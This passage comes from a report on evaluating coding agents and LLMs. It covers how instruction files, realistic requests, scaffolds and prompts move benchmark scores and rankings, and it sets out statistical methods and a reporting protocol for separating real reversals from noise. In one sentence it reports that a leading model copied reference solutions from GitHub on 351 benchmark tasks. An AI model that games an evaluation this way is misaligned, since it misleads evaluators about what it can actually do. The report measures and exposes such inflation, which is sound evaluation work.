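
None of the differences between conditions was significant, and Khatri's confidence intervals put them all below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. This is limited evidence because, according to a simulation in the same paper, an experiment of this size would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with reasonable reliability would require 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating each task more often can't make up for having too few tasks, because most of the variation is between tasks.

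Khatri argues that agents fail because they lack skill, while an instruction file supplies knowledge. In one near-miss, the agent built an entire optimisation step for a compiler but left a bug in it. In another, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In a follow-up test on two near-misses, the file never turned consistent failure into success. Claude Code solved the token task in two of three runs without a file, one of three with the file, and none with the wiki.

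This explanation is plausible for bugs in otherwise sound code, but it rests on only a handful of failures and fits some better than others. In one case the agent wrongly implemented a rule about which arguments a program should reject, and Khatri says that what was missing was an exact specification of behaviour. A clearer request could have supplied that, even if a general file about the repository could not.

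The files can still save time. One repository's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. On average, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and its working time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result is tentative because it comes from only five tasks.

Of the 15 shared tasks, six were borderline for exactly one of the two agents, meaning that agent sometimes solved them and sometimes didn't. If an evaluator selects tasks that are borderline for one agent, a new prompt will probably move that agent's score more than the other's. This difference would look like a model–prompt interaction, but it could come entirely from the choice of tasks.

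### Requests that resemble what users type

The user's request has a larger effect than the instruction file. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench's problem descriptions with 718 first requests that developers sent to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and at most added minor details such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark's descriptions were that sparse. The real requests were also mostly casual, while the benchmark's descriptions were mostly formal.

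Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 tasks from two SWE-bench versions, Verified and Pro, to match the real requests in both information and style. The code and the tests stayed the same. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, three times for each version:

| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
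| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model's score fell, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second because its score fell less than those of the two models just ahead of it. The other 19 of the 21 pairs of models kept their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81.

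MiMo's half-point lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is too small to mean much, since each model's score varied by about a point between runs. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points in the gap between the two models, but the averages in their table give a shift of only 1.5 points. MiMo's 2.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is somewhat more convincing. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, so the leading agents might cope better with sparse requests.

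To find out what caused the losses, Kim and colleagues varied the style and the information in the requests separately for four of the models. Putting the full request into a casual style made no significant difference for any of them, but removing some kinds of information did. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour added 7.1 to 8.9 points, while the steps for reproducing the bug and the details of the user's system had no measurable benefit. For new features, including the user's reason for wanting the feature added 3.4 points on average.

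An agent given the request "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" can find the crash by running the program, but unless the repository contains a clue, it can't tell whether the server should return an error or ignore the input. Stating the desired behaviour matters because the hidden tests accept only one of these.

All four models lost a similar amount when the desired behaviour was missing, so this information affected their scores much more than their ranking. Adding information had a similar effect on two models in another experiment. Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent rewrite SWE-bench's descriptions in a detailed standard format, which raised GPT-5.2 from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder from 30.3% to 46.9%. The agent had seen the correct solution but had been told not to reveal it, so the rewriting changed more than style. As with single prompts, the text's content matters more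 than its wording.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold replaces the system prompt and the tools at once. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The tasks come from a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers a single tool, a command line, and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

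| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.3 in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, but lower in Pi. Inkling has the largest spread but is last in all three, because its best score is four points below the worst score of either other model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have small spreads, but they change places because their scores are close.

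In Pi the order is reversed, with GLM-5.3 ahead of Kimi K3 by four tasks, 620 to 616. A fault in the test setup may explain most of this lead. Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In some runs, an agent rebuilt part of a project with that version and the grader then crashed. In Pi, five Kimi K3 runs and two GLM-5.3 runs failed this way. If all seven would otherwise have passed, GLM-5.3's lead would shrink to one task.

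GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve almost every task, so their scores can't vary much between scaffolds. The small spreads therefore don't prove that scaffolds hardly matter for strong models. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode but 41 in Pi, and Inkling ranged from 21 to 32. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, which is better evidence that it performs equally well in all three.

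The scaffold can affect token use more than it affects the score. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. A company might accept a score 1.6 points lower to halve its token use. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold tested.

Scores from early 2026 suggest larger shifts. In Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 76.0% in SWE-agent and 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent. It drops from second place to last among six models with scores for both scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder-Next rises from last to second, although its score increases by only half a point. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than Dan and colleagues' runs.

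### General advice in the prompt

Developers sometimes add advice to the prompt when they test their own models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked, and 81.4% with an extra paragraph in the prompt. In that paragraph, Anthropic told the model to use its tools as much as possible (ideally more than 100 times), write its own tests first, look for the root cause and cover all edge cases.

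The gain from 80.8% to 81.4% is small, equal to about three tasks. It would have put Opus 4.6 ahead of the older Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, in Anthropic's main table, but Anthropic used the score without the paragraph there. Opus 4.5 might also have gained from the advice, so 81.4% against 80.9% would not show that the newer model was better.

Advice can help much more on an open-ended task, where the agent decides how long to keep improving its answer. In one such task, an agent writes instructions for a poem generator and has to learn a hidden judge's taste from a limited number of scores. GPT-5.5's score (adjusted for each judge's difficulty) rose from 0.13 to 0.41 when its prompt included a note that the taste was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved with this kind of advice, and its score roughly doubled when a fresh agent also took over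 with a summary of the work each time the previous one stopped.

Encouragement alone did little. When a loop repeatedly prompted Opus 4.6 to work harder, the model reported in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half its budget left on average. A long appeal to make a real effort didn't help either. The successful note differed by including the fact that much better results were possible, which the agent had no way of knowing.

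SWE-bench leaves less room for this effect because each task already describes a specific problem to fix, and Opus 4.6 solved four fifths of the tasks without any advice.

### Reading developers' own scores

Release notes often combine scores from different scaffolds in one table, although a model can score considerably higher in a native scaffold, one made by its own developer. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The model scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, an independent scaffold, and 64.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8% in Terminus-2, which is higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's score in the same scaffold but lower than its score in Codex.

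A native scaffold doesn't always help. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the release notes for a model from Anthropic's Chinese competitor Z.ai, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 59.3% in Terminus-2 and 57.9% in the native Claude Code. For Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the developer's scores on DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, as 67.5% in the native Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent.

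The *GLM-5* notes also contain one of the largest reversals. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the older GLM-4.7 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 41.0% to 39.3% in Terminus-2 and trailed it by 32.8% to 46.4% in Claude Code. But the Terminus-2 runs had a two-hour limit and at most 8,192 tokens per reply, while the Claude Code runs had no time limit and up to 65,536 tokens. Zeng and colleagues also don't state whether they ran DeepSeek's model themselves. The scaffold may explain much of the 15-point swing, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

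For SWE-bench, Z.ai used the open-source scaffold OpenHands with a "tailored instruction prompt", but the notes don't include its text. GLM-5 scored 77.8%, one point above Kimi K2.5 at 76.8%. GLM-5's score is a fair measure of what it can do with a prompt made for it, but comparing the two scores can't show which model is better unless Kimi K2.5 also had its own tailored prompt or both models used the same one.

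A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex as products wants scores for each model in its native scaffold, because that is what its programmers will use. The comparison is fair if the tasks, time limits and internet access are the same. A company that has built its own scaffold learns little from native scores and should test every candidate model in that scaffold.

Internet access needs particular attention because the solutions to many benchmark tasks are public. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with a web search tool could therefore score higher even if its prompts and other tools are no better.

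Small differences between products may also come from other parts of the system. In a June 2026 table, R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a note that it used Codex, and Claude Fable 5 at 84.3%. The same table lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0%, although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 scored lower because a safety filter sometimes passed its work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The 84.3% score is the relevant one for customers, since the filter is part of the product, but it understates the underlying model's performance by almost four points, which is more than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5.

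## Telling a real change of order from noise, and reporting it

Two equally good models will almost never get the same score, so one appears to lead, and the other may lead if someone repeats the test with the same prompt. An evaluator has to check that chance alone would rarely produce a reversal before attributing it to the prompt.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs between experiments | What reduces its effect |
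|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The problems that happen to be in the benchmark | More tasks |
| Sampled outputs | The programs that the model happens to write | More samples per task |
| Prompts | The wording and style that the evaluator happens to choose | More prompts |
| Optimiser runs | The prompt that a search happens to find | More searches per model |

Sampling more answers per task can't make up for having too few tasks. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the tasks and a part from the samples, and only the latter shrinks when the model answers each task more often. Suppose a model solves 60% of HumanEval's 164 problems on average, and its chance of success varies between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is 3.8 points with one sample per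 problem and 3.3 with five. Even with unlimited samples it would be 3.1 points, because there are only 164 problems.

Sampling noise can also be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this happens when an experiment samples only one reply per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because the estimate may include variation between runs.

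In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the main sources of uncertainty together on MMLU. Average accuracy under four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the score. Messing left out a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so a single faulty prompt can make a benchmark look extremely sensitive to wording.

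The same experiment compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls for new questions first, then for new prompts once the questions ran out.

For optimised prompts, the search may be the largest source of noise. With the 4.0-point standard deviation between GEPA searches on HotpotQA, variation between searches alone would give the gap between two models a standard error of 5.7 points with one search per model, or 3.3 points with three.

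### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model meets every prompt on every task. The result for model m, prompt p and task t is then a sum:

$$y_{mpt} = \mu + M_m + P_p + (MP)_{mp} + T_t + \varepsilon_{mpt}$$

Here μ is the overall average, M is the model's general advantage, P is how much the prompt helps all the models, T is how easy the task is, (MP) is the model–prompt interaction, and ε is everything left over, including sampling noise.

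Suppose again that model A scores 80% and model B 77% under a vanilla prompt, and that they score 82% and 84% under a hand-written one. With the tasks averaged out, the scores break down like this:

| | Average | Model | Prompt | Model × prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vanilla | 80.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 | +1.25 | 80 |
| B, vanilla | 80.75 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 | 77 |
| A, hand-written | 80.75 | +0.25 | +2.25 | −1.25 | 82 |
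| B, hand-written | 80.75 | −0.25 | +2.25 | +1.25 | 84 |

The prompt term is the largest, but it adds the same amount to both models, so it can't change their order. The interaction takes A from three points ahead to two behind. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the change, 3 − (−2) = 5 points, without the full table.

Some tasks also suit some models better than others, so Messing's version includes an interaction between model and task. When two models share the same N tasks and V prompts, anything that affects both equally cancels out of the gap between them. The gap's squared standard error is then roughly

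$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_{MP}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NV}\right)$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of the term in its subscript. More tasks do nothing to the first fraction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing treated scaffolds as prompts and estimated σ for the interaction between model and scaffold at 3.5 points. If an evaluator tests two models in a single scaffold, that contributes 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, to the standard error of the gap, however many tasks there are. The leaderboard's own intervals separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's wider intervals separated none.

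The wider interval is right for a claim about prompts or scaffolds in general. A company that will use one fixed prompt can leave out the first fraction, because its result doesn't need to generalise to other prompts.

Each model has its own optimised prompts, so they don't fit neatly into the grid. The evaluator can treat "optimised" as one condition and average each model's scores over several prompt searches.

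### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test, which Cheng and Mastropaolo used to compare prompts, can also compare two models on the same tasks. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A statistic above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. Suppose A and B disagree on 48 of 500 tasks, with A ahead by 30 to 18. The statistic is 144/48 = 3.0, which gives p ≈ 0.08, so A's lead of 2.4 points could easily be luck. With a split of 33 to 15, the statistic would be 6.75 and p would be about 0.01. When A and B disagree on only a few tasks, an exact version of the test computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

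McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail per task. If there are several samples or several prompts, the paired bootstrap is more flexible:

1. For each task, average each model's results and take the difference.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the results for a task together.
3. Average the differences over the drawn tasks.
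4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval for the gap.

If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator can say which model is ahead. To test the interaction between model and prompt, the evaluator applies the same procedure to the change in the models' gap from one prompt to the other. A significant change doesn't prove a reversal, because the gap may only have shrunk. A reversal requires model A to be clearly ahead under one prompt and model B under the other.

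Both methods treat the tasks as independent draws. If many tasks come from the same few repositories, the bootstrap should draw whole repositories.

### Two reversals from the HELM study

Aali and colleagues' HELM experiment contains two reversals between o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each measured on 1,000 questions. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

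$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

On MMLU-Pro under HELM's usual prompt, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 76.3%, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.000177 + 0.000181) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points. These are the gaps in points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive gap means o3 Mini is ahead.

| | MMLU-Pro | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | +0.8 (1.9) | +13.0 (2.0) |
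| Each model's best prompt | −2.2 (1.8) | −0.6 (2.1) |
| Change in the gap | 3.0 (2.6) | 13.6 (2.9) |

As a rule of thumb, a gap has to be at least about twice its standard error to count as established. On MMLU-Pro, the lead under each prompt is smaller than that, and so is the change in the gap between prompts. The two models may have been equal under both prompts.

On MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, the gap changed by 4.7 standard errors, so the interaction is real. But Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is less than a third of its standard error, so the better prompts closed the gap without establishing a new order. The other results support this, since Claude was ahead by 1.1 points, behind by 0.6 and ahead by 0.4 with the three methods that included reasoning.

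Pairing the results by question would probably shrink the standard errors, because models tend to fail the same questions. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would fall by about 30%. On MMLU-Pro they would be roughly 1.3 percentage points, still too large to establish either order. By McNemar's test, Claude's lead of 22 questions would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 125 of the 1,000 questions. They would disagree on about 326 if their results were independent. o3 Mini's earlier lead of eight questions would be significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 16.

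On MedCalc-Bench, a correlation of 0.5 among all four sets of results would reduce the standard error of the change from 2.9 to 2.1, which would strengthen the case for an interaction. Claude's 0.6-point lead would still be well within the noise.

Aali and colleagues used McNemar's test on their paired results to compare prompting methods, not models. With results pooled over all models and benchmarks, reasoning prompts and both optimisers significantly beat HELM's usual prompt. This shows that the prompts raised scores, but not that any two models changed places.

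The MMLU-Pro case also depends on whether it is fairer to give both models the same prompt or to give each its best one. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, Claude led by 3.5 points, or 1.9 standard errors. A larger or paired test might well confirm that Claude is better under that prompt.

### How many tasks a small gap needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns the test around and asks how large a benchmark must be to detect a given gap. For an 80% chance of finding a true gap δ at the 5% level, the number of tasks is roughly

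$$N^* \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 15%, detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,900 tasks. HumanEval, with 164, can reliably detect only gaps of about 8.5 points.

Kotawala applied the full formula to 40 comparisons between five open models on an old public leaderboard. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met the 80% standard, while all 23 gaps above five points did. When calculations ignored the pairing, the number of tasks needed typically came out about twice as large.

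Detecting a gap between two models can take far more tasks when the tasks are related. Among the ten best models on a leaderboard for the full MMLU-Pro, one neighbouring pair was 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But the difference between the models was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions.

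### Rank intervals and the top of SWE-bench

Ranking many models involves many comparisons, and at the 5% level about one in 20 comparisons between equal models will look significant. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, deal with this by giving each model a range of positions. They compare each model with every other model using a paired test. A model's best possible position is one plus the number of significantly better models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. In a table of six, a model with one significantly better rival and two significantly worse ones has a range of second to fourth.

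To allow for the number of tests, Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/K, the second with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Bootstrapping the ranks directly is simpler but unreliable when models are truly tied. In their simulations with ties, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the intervals from their own method.

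On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring submissions near the top are too close to rank reliably. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025 with published results for each task. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Among the top thirty, McNemar's test found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The median gap between neighbours was one task, but in the median pair there were 61 tasks that one submission solved and the other did not. With 61 such tasks, a lead would have to be about 16 tasks to be significant.

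The top ten models all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only 164 could distinguish them. Dropping the uninformative tasks doesn't make neighbouring models easier to separate, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which two models agree. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on 209 informative tasks, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no separable neighbours. More tasks and a wider range of ability help. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs were separable.

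Adjacent submissions are the hardest to separate, but the top thirty are not all tied. Of the 435 pairs, 194 differed significantly before correction and 41 after it. Liu and colleagues also divided the thirty into groups, working down from the top. Each submission joins the current group unless it differs significantly from that group's top-ranked member, in which case it starts a new group. This gives groups of 8, 12 and 10, or of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction.

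They also tested interactions by bootstrapping how much the gap between two scaffolds changes from one model to another. Six of the nine interactions were significant after correction. In one, the gap between the scaffolds Agentless and epam-ai-run changed direction between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a shift of 15.1 points. Some of this shift may reflect changes over time, since three submissions of epam-ai-run with the same Claude model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The bootstrap doesn't account for this variation because it only resamples tasks.

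### The bias from choosing the best prompt on the test

If the evaluator uses the test set to choose the winning prompt, luck inflates that prompt's test score, just as it inflates a validation score. If the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of five will on average score 1.2 standard errors too high, and the best of 100 about 2.5. For a model that solves 75% of HumanEval, with one sample per problem, this adds about 4 points with five prompts and about 8.5 with 100.

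A developer who tries 100 prompts on its own model and only five on a rival gains an advantage of about 1.3 standard errors, or 4.5 points on HumanEval, even if the models and prompts are all equally good. In practice the advantage is usually smaller, because all the prompts run on the same tasks and so their random errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the advantage by about 30%.

The remedy is to choose on one set of tasks and score on another, as with an optimiser's prompts. If there are too few tasks for a permanent split, the evaluator can split them at random many times, choose on one half and score on the other each time, and average the results.

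*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 open-weight models and two ways of searching for prompts. Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Much of that gap isn't due to luck, because the reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts' scores, and a truly better prompt would also score above it. In that average, a prompt that scores 40% counts only about a tenth more than one that scores 30%.

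Their other results give a cleaner estimate of this bias. They chose the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Averaged over ten splits, the scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both steps. The bias is modest, but it is larger than many gaps between models ranked next to each other, and it would be larger on a smaller benchmark.

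### Whether the best prompt stays the best

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often the same prompt ranks first when the test questions change. They tested 20 hand-written prompts on each of three small open models, using random subsets of GSM8K and MMLU, with five subsets of each size. Even when the order of the prompts was largely the same across subsets, the best prompt often differed. For Phi-3-mini with 200 GSM8K questions, the average rank correlation between subsets was 0.91, but two subsets had the same best prompt only 20% of the time. For Mistral-7B with 200 MMLU questions, the best prompt was different in each of the five subsets.

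The prompts that swap first place usually have nearly equal scores, so picking the wrong one lowers a model's score only slightly. This makes the swaps less worrying for a comparison of models. But they also mean that "the best prompt for this model" is rarely reproducible, and that a search which returns a different prompt next time hasn't necessarily failed.

Du and colleagues recommend choosing prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is a prompt's average score minus a penalty for variability. They say this consistently matched or improved the results on GSM8K, but their table shows it doing worse in two GSM8K cases. Over all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, it did better in six, worse in four and tied in eight, so a simple average seems good enough.

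### Covering many prompts cheaply

PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced, was an early way to avoid the cost of a full crossed design. It runs a small share of the combinations of prompt and question and estimates the rest. In its basic form, the chance that a model answers question j correctly under prompt i is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

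where θ is the quality of the prompt and β the difficulty of the question. If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 2. The program picks combinations so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often, fits θ and β to the results, and fills in the missing combinations.

On MMLU, this accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates, using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. An evaluator who fits each model separately can compare two models at each of these points. Under the basic formula, a good prompt helps on every question, so the method can miss a prompt that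 helps with some kinds of task and harms others.

Later work has built on PromptEval and addressed questions it left open. Neuhof and Benjamini took its published results for 15 models, averaged each model's score on each question over the 100 prompts, and calculated rank intervals. They found several distinct groups of models in high-school macroeconomics, but couldn't separate any of the models in abstract algebra. Zhang and colleagues point out that PromptEval assumes a fixed set of prompts. If the prompts come from a search, taking the highest estimate brings back the selection bias, even when every combination has been run. Messing starts with a small crossed pilot and uses its variances to decide whether the remaining budget should go to more tasks, prompts or repeats.

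### A protocol

1. Before running anything, write down the question (one shared prompt, the average over prompts, or the best prompt for each model) and the smallest gap that would affect the decision. Check with Kotawala's formula that the benchmark has enough tasks to detect it.
2. Set aside tasks for writing and choosing prompts. Repair the extractor and the token limits on these tasks, and leave the test tasks alone.
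3. Prepare several prompts in each style, for example three vanilla and three hand-written. One prompt per style can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of its wording.
4. Run at least three optimiser searches per model, with the same optimiser, seed prompt, sample tasks and number of rollouts. Choose each search's winner on validation tasks.
5. Run every model on every shared prompt and every test task, with several samples each. Two models, six prompts, 500 tasks and three samples make 18,000 programs. If that is too expensive, reduce the samples first. Run each model's optimised prompts on the same tasks.
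6. Save the result for every task, and bootstrap the gap under each style and the change in the gap between styles. Use Holm's correction if there are more than a few comparisons.
7. Report a reversal only if each model leads clearly under one of the two styles. If only the change in the gap is clear, report an interaction.

### What to report

- The full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and the optimised prompts, with the exact model versions and settings.
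- The tuning budget for each model, counting prompts that people tried by hand, and which tasks served to choose the winners.
- Scores for each style of prompt, with the unoptimised score beside the optimised one.
- The number of prompts, samples and searches behind each score, and how much the scores varied between them.
- A 95% interval for every gap, with a note on what it covers. An interval from resampling tasks leaves out the variation between prompts and searches.
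- The result for each task, so that others can run paired tests.
- Ties as ties. If the test can't separate two models, they should share a position or have overlapping rank intervals. This doesn't prove that they are equal, so the interval should stand beside the tie. For MedCalc-Bench, a fair summary would be that o3 Mini led by 13.0 points under HELM's usual prompt (95% interval 9.1 to 16.9), and that the two models tied when each used its best prompt (Claude ahead by 0.6, interval −3.6 to 4.8).
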